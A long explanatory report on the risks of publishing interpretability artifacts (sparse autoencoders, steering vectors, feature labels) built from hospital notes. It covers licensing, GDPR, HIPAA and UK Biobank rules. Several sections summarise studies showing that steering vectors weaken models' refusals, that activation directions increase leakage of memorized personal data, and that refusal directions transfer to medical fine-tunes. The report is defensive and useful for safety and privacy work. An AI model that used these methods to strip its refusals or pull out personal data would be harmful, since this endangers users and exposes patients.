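If a hospital makes a steering vector from its own notes, 128 examples of each kind is a small group for differential privacy (DP). With PSA and noise of 0.02, 128 pairs in a single layer would give an epsilon of about 2.9, which is outside the range where the formula is proved. The vector would need its own noise even if the hospital had fine-tuned the model with DP.

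## How steering can weaken refusals and privacy protections

A steering vector made entirely from invented text reveals nothing about patients, but using it can still cause harm. Vectors made for harmless purposes can make a model more likely to comply with dangerous requests, and other vectors can make it reveal more of the personal details it has memorized. A publisher has to know how large these effects are and whether outsiders could produce them without the published vectors.

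### Side effects of ordinary vectors

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six open models: Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them explicitly about refusing. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, both as written and with two simple kinds of adversarial wording. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

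Li and colleagues found that steering raised the rate of harmful compliance by up to 57 percentage points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 points for others. An increase of 57 points would take a model from a 10% compliance rate to 67%.

Most changes were much smaller. On requests as written, the average change for each model was between 1.5 and 4.2 percentage points in either direction. With adversarial wording, the average reached 20.6 points in Qwen 14B. In the paper's opening example, that model's rate rises from 4% without steering to 42% with the self-awareness vector alone, and to 80% when adversarial wording is added. The rise to 42% is unusual, since changes without adversarial wording were typically under 15 points.

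A trait's name doesn't reliably predict how steering toward it will affect harmful compliance. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised harmful compliance, as one might expect, since it makes a model more agreeable. But steering toward coordinating with other AIs and steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights both lowered it. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so a vector that lowers harmful compliance isn't necessarily a good one.

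Li and colleagues argue that steering left the models' general abilities intact, which would rule out the explanation that it simply broke them. Two test results weaken this argument. On a trivia test, each of the four Qwen models got exactly the same score with every vector tried as with none, so the steering may not have been active during that test. On a broader knowledge test, Qwen 7B's score moved by up to 12 points.

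*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same kind of side effect from vectors with even more mundane purposes, such as formatting answers as structured data. These vectors weakened refusals in Llama and Gemma models, and attacks that adapt to the model succeeded up to 99% of the time. A hospital could easily want such a vector, for instance to make a model write discharge summaries in a fixed format.

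### Overlap with the refusal direction

The main explanation is geometric. In many chat models, activations on harmful requests differ from those on harmless ones along a fairly consistent direction, and moving an activation along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse. Researchers call this the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ measures how far they overlap:

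$$\cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, the refusal direction is $(0, 1)$, and the model refuses whenever the second number is above 1. A harmful request produces the activation $(1, 2)$, so the model refuses. A vector for a cheerful tone is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.6, so it also points partly away from refusal. Adding it twice gives $(2.6, 0.8)$, and the model complies, even though the vector was only meant to change its tone. Subtracting it twice from the original activation gives $(-0.6, 3.2)$, and the model refuses more firmly.

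For each model, Li and colleagues compared the nine vectors' overlap with the refusal direction to their effect on harmful compliance. In the main test, which used one of the adversarial wordings, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, meaning that vectors pointing more toward refusal tended to reduce harmful compliance more. For Qwen 3B, the correlation was 0.15 in this test, but −0.82 and −0.94 in the other two.

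Overlap with a single refusal direction is a good warning sign but accounts for only a small part of the damage. In the toy example, removing the part of $(0.8, -0.6)$ that lies along $(0, 1)$ leaves $(0.8, 0)$, which makes the tone more cheerful without affecting refusals. When Li and colleagues did this to their vectors, the changes in harmful compliance mostly shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which they removed one, or that later layers partly rebuild what was removed.

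### Separating the safety cost from the wanted effect

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, replied to this problem with a method that learns which part of a vector to remove. It searches for a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ of length 1 and replaces the vector with

$$\mathbf{v}^* = \mathbf{v} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

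The goal of the search is to find a new vector that brings the steered model's refusals of harmful requests back to at least their normal level. The new vector must have nearly the same effect on the wanted trait as the old one, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

The tests of the method covered three models, vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness), and seven kinds of harmful prompt. Three of the seven were attacks that the search had not used. The table gives the average rate of harmful compliance, then the rate for the worst combination of trait and attack.

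| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The paper's text describes the worst case on Qwen 7B as an increase of over 63%, but 63.5% is the rate itself, and the increase was 20 points. The new vectors are a large improvement either way. Across all 126 combinations of model, steering strength and attack that Li and Kasneci report, they never raised harmful compliance by more than 4.6 points over the unsteered model, and they lowered it in 71.

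The new vectors also kept most of their intended effect. On average, they had 105% of the original vectors' effect on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B. For Qwen 14B, this fell to about 75% when steering toward a trait. False refusals of ordinary instructions barely changed. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama refused up to about 4 percentage points more often with the new vectors than with the old ones.

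However, calling this "separable" is generous. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in one experiment on Llama, harmful compliance fell slightly below normal, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the effect on the wanted trait reversed. The search can find a good direction to remove only because the constraints keep it away from bad ones nearby. The main results also come from only three traits, which Li and Kasneci chose because models respond strongly to them.

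Cleaning a vector this way lets a hospital change a model's writing style without also losing its refusals. It doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, since that person can use another vector. A publisher who cleans a vector should also withhold the original, because subtracting the cleaned vector from it reveals the direction that was removed.

### Directions that increase disclosure of personal data

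The benchmark in the audit includes requests that violate privacy, but Li and colleagues report only overall rates, and their models had no patients' records to disclose. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure more directly in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (PII stands for personally identifiable information). They fine-tuned three models, the largest being Llama 3 8B, on one of two email collections (the Enron messages, or messages between members of the World Wide Web Consortium). For each model, they looked for directions that make it more likely to write email addresses, phone numbers or personal names, whatever the prompt.

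They then ran two existing extraction methods with and without the added directions, and counted how many distinct details from the training emails appeared in 200,000 generated texts. The largest absolute gain was in names from the Llama model trained on Enron, which rose 35%, from 38,411 to 51,810. Phone numbers from another model rose from 2,299 to 3,506.

Steering increased disclosure in 15 of 18 comparisons with one extraction method and in 12 of 18 with the other, but many of the gains were tiny. The median change across all 36 comparisons was an increase of about 2%. In the worst case for extraction, the number of email addresses extracted from the Llama model trained on the Consortium's messages fell from 3,840 to 273.

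The count of names probably overstates memorization. A model that writes more names of any kind will match more of the names in the training emails by chance, especially common ones, and the study did not compare the results with those of a model that never saw the emails. The increase in phone numbers is better evidence of memorization, because a model is very unlikely to guess a particular person's number.

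Marchyok and colleagues found these directions using text the model had generated, without any of the training emails. Software marked anything in that text that looked like a personal detail. Many of the marked details were invented, but the proportion of real ones had no consistent effect on the results. The directions therefore seem to represent writing personal details in general, and steering with them also brings out memorized ones.

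Even if a hospital keeps its notes private and never publishes a steering vector, someone with the model's weights might still find a direction that makes the model disclose more. The method needs the weights because it calculates how small changes inside the model affect its output. Nobody seems to have tried it on a model trained on clinical notes. The results may not carry over, because software can mark names and phone numbers by their form, whereas a diagnosis is sensitive only when it is linked to a particular patient.

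The same directions can also reduce disclosure. When Marchyok and colleagues subtracted them in GPT-Neo, the smallest model, the number of names extracted with one method fell from 21,651 to 18,089. That reduction of 3,562 is the largest they count as a success, and it left 84% of the names exposed. In a few tests, the number of extracted details fell to zero or nearly zero, but the model's text also got worse. Fine-tuning with differential privacy was also effective, but it made the model much less useful.

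A hospital might publish a direction like this as a privacy tool, for others to subtract when they run its model, but anyone who downloads it could add it instead. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) warns of the same risk with directions that improve safety. Bodin and colleagues found that the vectors that made their models refuse harmless requests also made them comply with harmful ones.

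### From a base model to its medical versions

Many clinical models are fine-tuned versions of public chat models. If a steering direction from the public model also works in the clinical one, a hospital gains little by keeping its own version private.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried two ways of repairing refusals in a medical version of Llama-2 7B. Before the repair, a strong automated attack succeeded on 31% of harmful requests. Strengthening refusals with the medical model's own refusal direction reduced this to 25%, and using the original chat model's direction reduced it to 4%.

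A refined version of the method reduced compliance with harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6% in a medical version of Llama-2 and from 20.0% to 5.4% in a medical version of Gemma 2. Scores on two tests of medical knowledge did not change, and false refusals rose by no more than 0.3 points.

Chhabra and colleagues used the transferred direction only to strengthen refusals. But if the original model's direction still controls refusals after medical fine-tuning, it can presumably weaken them too. Public SAEs transfer similarly. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gemma Scope SAEs trained on a base model reconstructed most of the chat version's refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for SAEs trained further on chat data.

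Fine-tuning can weaken refusals before anyone publishes an interpretability artifact or steers the model. In one comparison in *RefusalGuard* (2026), training a Llama model on ordinary medical exam questions reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests to between 62% and 67%. This effect may matter more to a hospital than any steering vector, and the hospital can easily measure it by testing the model before and after fine-tuning.

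Most of these experiments used models released in 2023 or 2024 that answer without reasoning first. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought, the reasoning that newer models write before they answer, disrupts simple steering of refusal. The numbers above may therefore be too high for newer models, whose safeguards need to be tested separately.

### Defenses trained into models

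Developers can also try to train a model so that its refusals are hard to remove. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such defenses, six from earlier work and one new, on eight open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The new defense trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests no longer differ along the direction an attacker would estimate, while keeping the model's normal answers and refusals.

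A model that produces gibberish or refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so counting harmful answers alone would reward broken models. Brugere and colleagues therefore scored each defended model after attack as

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \text{quality} \times \text{knowledge kept},$$

where each term runs from 0 to 1. Quality is the lowest of three measures: how often the text is coherent, how often it answers the question, and how often the model accepts harmless requests. One defense reduced harm on a small Llama model to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. Its quality could be no higher than 0.14, and its final score was 0.09, well below the 0.38 of the same model with no defense.

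Across the eight models, the average score was 0.47 with no defense, 0.56 with the best earlier defense and 0.80 with the new method. Two of the six earlier defenses averaged lower than no defense, and all six scored lower than no defense on at least two models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the most effective attack produced a harm score of 0.85 with no defense and 0.17 with the new method.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's inventors. Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their search to the defended model or fine-tune it again, and they say their method makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Training a model on more varied refusals is simpler and may also help. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that it can weaken attacks that remove the model's refusal direction.

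O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified SAE features linked to refusal while a model was running, to defend it against attacks. The model resisted attacks better but lost some of its general ability. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip this steering, just as they can skip edits that delete private features.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls protections for open-weight models immature and finds more promise in filtering harmful topics out of the data before training. The privacy equivalent would be to remove names and other identifiers from the notes before training, because steering cannot bring out a name the model was never trained on.

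### What publication adds when the weights are public

Publishing a steering vector that weakens refusals adds little risk when the model's weights are public, because someone who wants a model that never refuses can already download one. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average. Brugere and colleagues note that a one-click tool for removing refusals is also already available.

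The counterargument is that published artifacts reduce the skill and time that steering requires. Morise's experiments show how much work a public SAE can save, though their main task was only to steer a model toward different types of question, which is harmless. Morise had to train an SAE on 77 million activations for a Llama model but could use an existing one from Gemma Scope for Gemma. Labels save more work because they let people search for a concept by name. These savings help both researchers and attackers, and they matter most to people with little expertise.

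The one-click tools have already removed most of that barrier for refusals, but disclosure of personal data may be different. Marchyok and colleagues needed less than an hour on one graphics card to find a direction for a single layer, not counting the time to generate the text, but they also had to design the search. A ready-made direction for a particular clinical model would spare an attacker that work. No study seems to have measured how much work this would save, for instance by giving one group the weights and another the weights plus the artifacts, then comparing their progress.

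Even so, publishing a model's weights creates much more risk than publishing a steering vector. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. A hospital worried about a direction that exposes patients' names has a stronger reason to withhold the model than the direction. A license can forbid such uses, but it can't prevent someone who has the weights from computing the direction.

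### Closed models and hosted steering

If a hospital keeps its model's weights private and offers only a chat window, outsiders cannot apply a steering vector to the model. Publishing a vector then adds almost no risk of misuse, although the vector might still leak information about its source data. The risk of misuse would rise if the hospital later released the weights or someone stole them, because the hospital could not withdraw the published vector.

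A hosted service that lets users steer a model lies between these cases. Ember, launched by the interpretability company Goodfire, gave developers access to the features of models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire said its safety measures included removing features associated with dangerous, explicit or malicious content, filtering user inputs and model outputs, and giving safety researchers access to the removed features on request. It reports removing about 30% of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% in the one for the 70B model. By February 2026 it had deprecated its SAE demo and API, according to a note on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

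Removing features with alarming labels blocks the most obvious misuse but misses harmful features with harmless-sounding labels. In Li and colleagues' audit, for example, vectors for openness and self-awareness weakened refusals. To catch such features, an operator would have to test how each one changes the model's responses to harmful requests, alone and preferably in combination. Filters on the model's output are a useful second layer because they don't depend on how the user steered the model.

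The operator of a hosted service can also fix mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to every user, while developers of open-weight models can't make anyone install an update.

Publishing a vector could increase the risk most if a hosted clinical model accepted any vector a user supplied. Users without the weights could not run Marchyok and colleagues' search, but they could upload a vector that the hospital had published. They might also compute one from the public model the clinical model was based on, as Chhabra and colleagues' results suggest for refusals. Withholding the hospital's vectors would block only the first route, while restricting users to a fixed menu of tested vectors would block both.

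## How artifacts are released today and which rules apply

Google and Alibaba both let anyone download SAEs for their general-purpose language models, but under very different conditions. A hospital that published SAEs for a clinical model would also have to follow data-protection law, and researchers who use a shared collection of health records also have to follow that collection's terms.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

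Google released the first Gemma Scope under two standard licenses. According to *gemma-scope / LICENSE*, Apache 2.0 covers the software and the Creative Commons license CC BY 4.0 covers everything else, which would include the SAEs. Both licenses let people copy, change and sell the material if they keep the required credits. Google's Hugging Face page for the successor, *gemma-scope-2*, also lists CC BY 4.0.

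The model card for one part of the collection, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, has no warning about misuse and no list of forbidden uses. It does explain how to choose between dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features, and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000.

An SAE can't steer anything by itself. Users also need the Gemma 3 model, which has its own terms, so any limits Google sets on the model's use still apply when they use it with the SAE. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, bind anyone who uses or distributes the listed Gemma models or "Model Derivatives". Gemma 4 has a separate license. A hospital that fine-tuned Gemma and trained an SAE on the result would have to check whether its SAE counts as a derivative.

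### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team set stricter terms. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released two SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, or 544 in all. They concede that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". They forbid using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and they also forbid creating or spreading harmful content, such as violent or discriminatory material. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the files, and the project's owner has final authority to interpret the rules. A mirrored copy of Qwen's model card repeats the ban and lists a custom license called "qwen".

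The scope of the first rule is unclear. Suppose a company's English chatbot sometimes switches to Chinese, and the company suppresses a Chinese-language feature to stop it. A literal reading would forbid this, because it interferes with the model for a commercial purpose. But the report demonstrates this same repair, and Alibaba Cloud promotes the SAEs as a way to control a model's output and improve its training.

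The team's own experiments show why it might worry. Qwen models occasionally get stuck repeating themselves, and the team wanted more examples of this failure to train against. They found features linked to repetition and amplified them, which made the model repeat itself on demand. Deng and colleagues note that SAE steering works well for this because bad behavior is easier to induce than correct answers. Repetition is harmless, but someone could try the same method with a feature linked to harmful behavior.

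The ban doesn't mention personal data, although the SAEs' training text may contain some. Alibaba Cloud reports that the team trained each SAE on 500 million tokens sampled from the pretraining data of the model it explains. Any personal text in the sample could therefore have influenced both the SAE and the model, and outsiders can't inspect the sample because the data is in-house. A single web page would have had little effect on the SAE, but text that appears on thousands of pages could have had more.

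A ban also covers only the files it comes with. Anyone who dislikes Alibaba's conditions could make another SAE or use Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026), an independent SAE for one of the same models. It is released under Apache 2.0 and took about four hours to make on a single consumer graphics card. It is probably cruder than Alibaba's, because four hours at the reported speed is enough for fewer than 80 million tokens.

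Some publishers explain an SAE's limits instead of forbidding particular uses. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) published SAEs in *REINS SAE* for a project on strengthening refusals. They warn in the card that good reconstruction scores don't establish what any single feature means or whether it is safe, and that nobody should treat the SAEs as a general safety system. A hospital planning to use such features to protect patients' data would learn more from this warning than from a list of banned content.

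### Browsing sites and filtered releases

A hosting site can also limit access. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* pages let visitors browse the features, but the option to run their own text is switched off, and anyone who wants it has to contact the team. The site doesn't say why, though the reason may be the cost of running the models. The restriction would block attacks in which someone submits a suspected record and studies which features fire, but it wouldn't protect anyone whose text appears on the cards.

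Goodfire removed features with dangerous labels from its hosted service, but no open SAE release appears to have done the same. Filtering would offer little protection in an open release, since anyone with the model can train a new SAE. The closest example involving health data is *TRAIL-UKB*, which plans to screen its cards and withhold participants' timelines.

### Risk statements in conference papers

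Authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, fill in a checklist about their work. One item covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and gives pretrained language models, image generators and scraped data sets as examples.

Zhang and Wang (2026) marked this item as not applicable in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They had released code, results and SAEs they trained on three language models. They described the SAEs as artifacts attached to small and medium-sized models "with no demonstrated dual-use risk" (dual use means a tool can serve both good and harmful ends). Another SAE paper, from February 2026, gave the same answer, stating that its SAEs and code "pose no meaningful misuse risk". These two papers show how some researchers reason about the question, but not how common such answers are.

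Both answers are reasonable for the files concerned. The researchers used models and data that were already public, so an attacker gains little from their SAEs. Zhang and Wang's wording is more careful because it leaves open that someone might demonstrate a risk later. Li and colleagues have already demonstrated one for steering vectors, in models as small as 3 billion parameters.

The same sentence would be much less convincing in a hospital's paper. A model's size gives some indication of how much damage its misuse could do, but a small model can still memorize patients' records, as Stibbe and colleagues' overtrained model did. Dual use is also the wrong test for privacy, because a feature card can disclose a diagnosis to a reader who has no harmful purpose.

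Other parts of the checklist could catch such a case. The guidance on broader impacts lists privacy as a possible harm and gated release (access only for approved users) as a remedy. Under the item on new assets, authors should discuss consent from the people whose assets they used, and another item covers ethics review for research on human subjects. But the examples in the safeguards item don't include SAEs or stored activations, so authors could honestly mark that item as not applicable without considering the data the SAE was trained on.

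NeurIPS encourages authors to share code and data, but its checklist allows them to answer "no". Reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution. A team with artifacts made from patients' records can withhold them and explain why.

### When European law treats an artifact as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, so if an EU hospital's artifact counts as anonymous, the hospital can publish it without following the GDPR's restrictions on sharing personal data.

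The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The Irish authority requested the opinion to get a consistent approach across Europe, according to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, using means they are reasonably likely to use.

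This test applies to models. An SAE is a small model, so the opinion presumably covers it, even though it is trained on activations instead of notes. A steering vector or a feature card isn't a model in any ordinary sense, so a hospital would have to rely on the general definition of personal data for those.

The opinion also covers models built on unlawfully processed data. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* explains that regulators can fine a developer who keeps using such a model or order the developer to delete data, and that an organization deploying someone else's model has to check where the model came from. If the same reasoning applies to SAEs, a university that builds a product on a hospital's SAE may need to ask how the hospital obtained the notes used to train it. An order to delete the SAE would not remove copies that people had already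 downloaded.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted broader draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which sets out three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Roughly, nobody should be able to pick out one person's record, connect it to other data about that person, or infer something further about them. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the publisher has to investigate further, in particular whether an isolated record would let someone single out an individual.

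Stored activations do badly on all three criteria. The EDPB warns that re-identification is more likely to succeed with detailed, record-level data with many dimensions, and an activation file can hold thousands of numbers for every token of every note. For example, each brain scan embedding describes one person, and Bajar and colleagues could link these embeddings to other scans and infer the person's sex from them.

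The other artifacts vary more. A feature card that quotes a note isolates a record. A card with averages over hundreds of patients would probably pass, unless nearly all of them share a sensitive diagnosis. SAE weights are the hardest to judge, because they contain no records and nobody has published a membership test against them.

If someone did develop such a test, the EDPB would want publishers to judge an attack by whether its answers are precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently, not by its average accuracy alone. The guidelines also define a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual. A patient's 14 notes therefore form one record, which is also the right unit for differential privacy.

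### Who could identify the patients

The same file can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. Because the institute decides for itself how to use the excerpts, whether they are personal data in its hands depends on whether it could realistically identify the patients.

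For a contractor working on the hospital's behalf, however, the data is personal if the hospital can identify the patients. So a hospital that pays a company to label SAE features from its notes is still sharing personal data, even if it removes the names first.

Such distinctions matter little when a file is published to the whole world. The EDPB cites a case about a press release in which the EU's Court of Justice considered what investigative journalists could find out, because the release was partly for them. By the same logic, a hospital that put activations on Hugging Face would have to consider readers who can run an algorithm like SIPIT, which turns activations back into text. The EDPB also offers a simplified approach that ignores differences in people's abilities. This approach can classify some anonymous data as personal, but for a public download the two approaches should usually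 lead to similar results.

The hospital might have to tell patients about the recipients of their data even if those recipients couldn't identify anyone. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court ruled that the duty to tell people about recipients depends on whether the data is personal for the organization that collects it, at the time of collection.

The guidelines could still change. Their public consultation ran until October 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). EU institutions have also been negotiating a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus, which could change the definition of personal data (Captain Compliance, *EDPB draft guidelines on anonymization and AI web scraping spotlight re-identification risks*, 2026).

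### US hospitals and shared research data

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law that US hospitals follow, stops restricting health information once a hospital has de-identified it. The hospital can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, as long as it has no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. It can instead have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

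HIPAA doesn't name interpretability artifacts, but it covers them if they contain patients' information. A search for names and dates wouldn't flag the label "beekeeper with transfusion-related hepatitis C". But HIPAA's list of identifiers also includes any other unique identifying characteristic, and being the only beekeeper in town might count as one. A brain scan embedding that identifies the person scanned might count too.

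Removing identifiers makes little sense for SAE weights, since no single number in the file is a name or a date. A hospital would probably need an expert, who would have to run new tests.

Researchers who work with de-identified records usually have to sign an agreement. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC-IV hospital records, requires users to promise not to share the data or try to identify anyone. Publishing activations from which others could rebuild the records would defeat the purpose of that promise and probably violate its terms. It is less clear whether the promise covers an SAE trained on the same records, because the promise is about the data and nobody has shown how much of it an SAE retains.

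### UK Biobank

UK Biobank's AI rules, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, define parameters as the variables a model learns in training, such as neural network weights. UK Biobank expects researchers to describe these parameters when they publish. An SAE's weights fit the definition, but describing weights is different from releasing them, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether researchers may publish an SAE.

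The policy is clearer about results, requiring anything a trained model generates to follow UK Biobank's guidance on minimum numbers, which is meant to protect participants' confidentiality. A stored activation for one participant would presumably fail this requirement because it describes only one person. Statistics on feature cards would have to cover enough people, and a count of the positions where a feature fires can't guarantee that.

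Publishing code can also expose data by accident. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* forbids putting participant-level data in code repositories, even with identifiers removed. According to the policy, staff spot such cases within 24 hours and have the data taken down quickly. This mistake is easy to make in interpretability work because researchers often use notebooks that save output alongside the code. A notebook that displays the examples that activate a feature most strongly would contain participants' histories, even if the researcher meant to share only the code.

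Enforcement became much stricter in 2026, after health data from UK Biobank appeared for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) traced three cases and believes the people involved exported de-identified participant-level data from its research platform. In one case, a temporary employee who wasn't registered on the project accessed the platform through a registered researcher's account.

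UK Biobank temporarily suspended access to its platform while it introduced a strict limit on the size of exported files, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. It also began checking exports daily and planned an automated checking system for around the end of 2026. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that UK Biobank has since accepted recommendations to block all future downloads of participant-level data and to have existing copies removed. Many research groups still hold copies from before 2024, when UK Biobank moved to platform-only access.

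A size limit would stop large collections of activations, but size is a poor guide to the risk from other artifacts. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers takes up only about 16 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, but it could be an average over only 20 patients. One of the larger Qwen-Scope SAEs, with 131,072 features, takes up about two gigabytes at the same precision, although it summarizes hundreds of millions of tokens. An automated checker might also miss activations, because a table of unlabeled numbers doesn't look like a medical record.

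### A secure environment that exports no models

Some organizations keep health data in a secure research environment, where researchers analyze it remotely and staff check the results before releasing them. These checks traditionally focus on tables and charts, where a reviewer can see that a cell covers only two people. Reviewers can't inspect the weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for privacy risks in the same way.

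UK LLC, which links health and other records to long-running population studies, refuses to export any AI model. Its December 2025 policy warned that models could disclose information, especially when trained on sensitive participant data, but still let researchers ask to import them. By May 2026, UK LLC had also banned importing pretrained models and model weights, though it keeps the policy under review.

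The import ban may affect interpretability research more than the export ban. Researchers can't bring in a public language model to fine-tune, or an existing SAE to study it with. If UK LLC approved the project, they could still train a small model from scratch and build an SAE for it, but both would have to stay inside the research environment.

The policy doesn't mention SAEs or steering vectors. An SAE is a trained neural network, so the export ban almost certainly covers it. A steering vector is harder to classify. A reviewer might treat it as an ordinary statistic because it is only a list of averages, but its sole purpose is to change how a model behaves. Feature labels and tables of counts most resemble the results that secure environments already release, and reviewers could apply their usual minimum group sizes to them.

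## A release procedure for interpretability artifacts

No one seems to have published a procedure for releasing interpretability artifacts made from sensitive data. The nearest equivalent is *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI projects in the secure environments where researchers analyze health records. It divides a project into six phases, from design to release, and makes 28 recommendations. It assigns each one to a role, such as the researcher or the staff who check outputs, and ranks it as something that person must, should or could do.

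A hospital could adapt this approach to SAEs, labels, activations and steering vectors by making six decisions in order. Some are based on measured leaks, some on practices already used by statisticians and in secure environments, and the rest, which have neither as a guide, on caution.

| Decision | Question | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the data | Which data sets influenced each file? | Established disclosure practice |
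| 2. Record what is public | What can outsiders already get? | Established disclosure practice |
| 3. Estimate what the file adds | What could someone do with it that they can't do now? | Caution |
| 4. Test the file | Can an attack tell whose records went into it? | Measurement |
| 5. Choose the form of release | Who gets the file, and where? | Measurement if the test is informative, otherwise caution |
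| 6. Document and plan corrections | What happens if the hospital was wrong? | Established disclosure practice |

### Listing the data and what is already public

A hypothetical hospital has fine-tuned a public language model on 180,000 notes from 12,000 patients, after software removed the names. Only its doctors can use the model, through a chat window. Before fine-tuning, the hospital's researchers set aside the notes of another 4,000 patients, chosen at random. They then trained an SAE on the model's activations for the 180,000 notes and used a local language model to label its features. They also used consultations with 300 patients to make a steering vector that makes the model flag uncertain diagnoses. They want to publish the SAE, the labels and the vector.

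The researchers start by listing every data set behind each file. The notes influenced the SAE directly and through the model, and the labeling model also read passages from them. The researchers trace the 300 consultations and find that all of them came from the hospital's HIV clinic, so just knowing that a patient is in the set would reveal their probable diagnosis. The list should also include data that only influenced a choice, such as the consultations used to decide which layer to steer.

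Next, they record what outsiders can already get. Statistics offices make a similar check before publishing a table. Here, the original language model is public, and so is an SAE for it. A journal article by the same team names the clinics and years the notes came from, and local newspapers have covered a few unusual cases. The hospital should also note what it might publish later, especially its own model's weights.

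### Estimating what each file adds

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a five-part form for anyone who wants to restrict a research artifact. The form covers who could misuse the artifact and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it. It also covers the chosen level of release and a date or condition for reconsidering it. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The form is designed to assess misuse, so a hospital would need to fill it in a second time for the risk to patients.

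The steering vector adds little risk of misuse because outsiders can't use the clinical model. Its risk to patients is much higher because of the HIV clinic. The labels are risky because readers can understand them without any other material.

The SAE is harder to judge. Outsiders don't have the clinical model, but they could run a suspected note through the public model it was based on and pass those activations through the hospital's SAE. This would probably work less well than using the clinical model, though nobody knows how much less.

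Crespi-Boixader and colleagues sort projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a leak. When the likelihood is unknown, the tier has to depend on severity, so the steering vector belongs in the highest tier.

### Designing the privacy test

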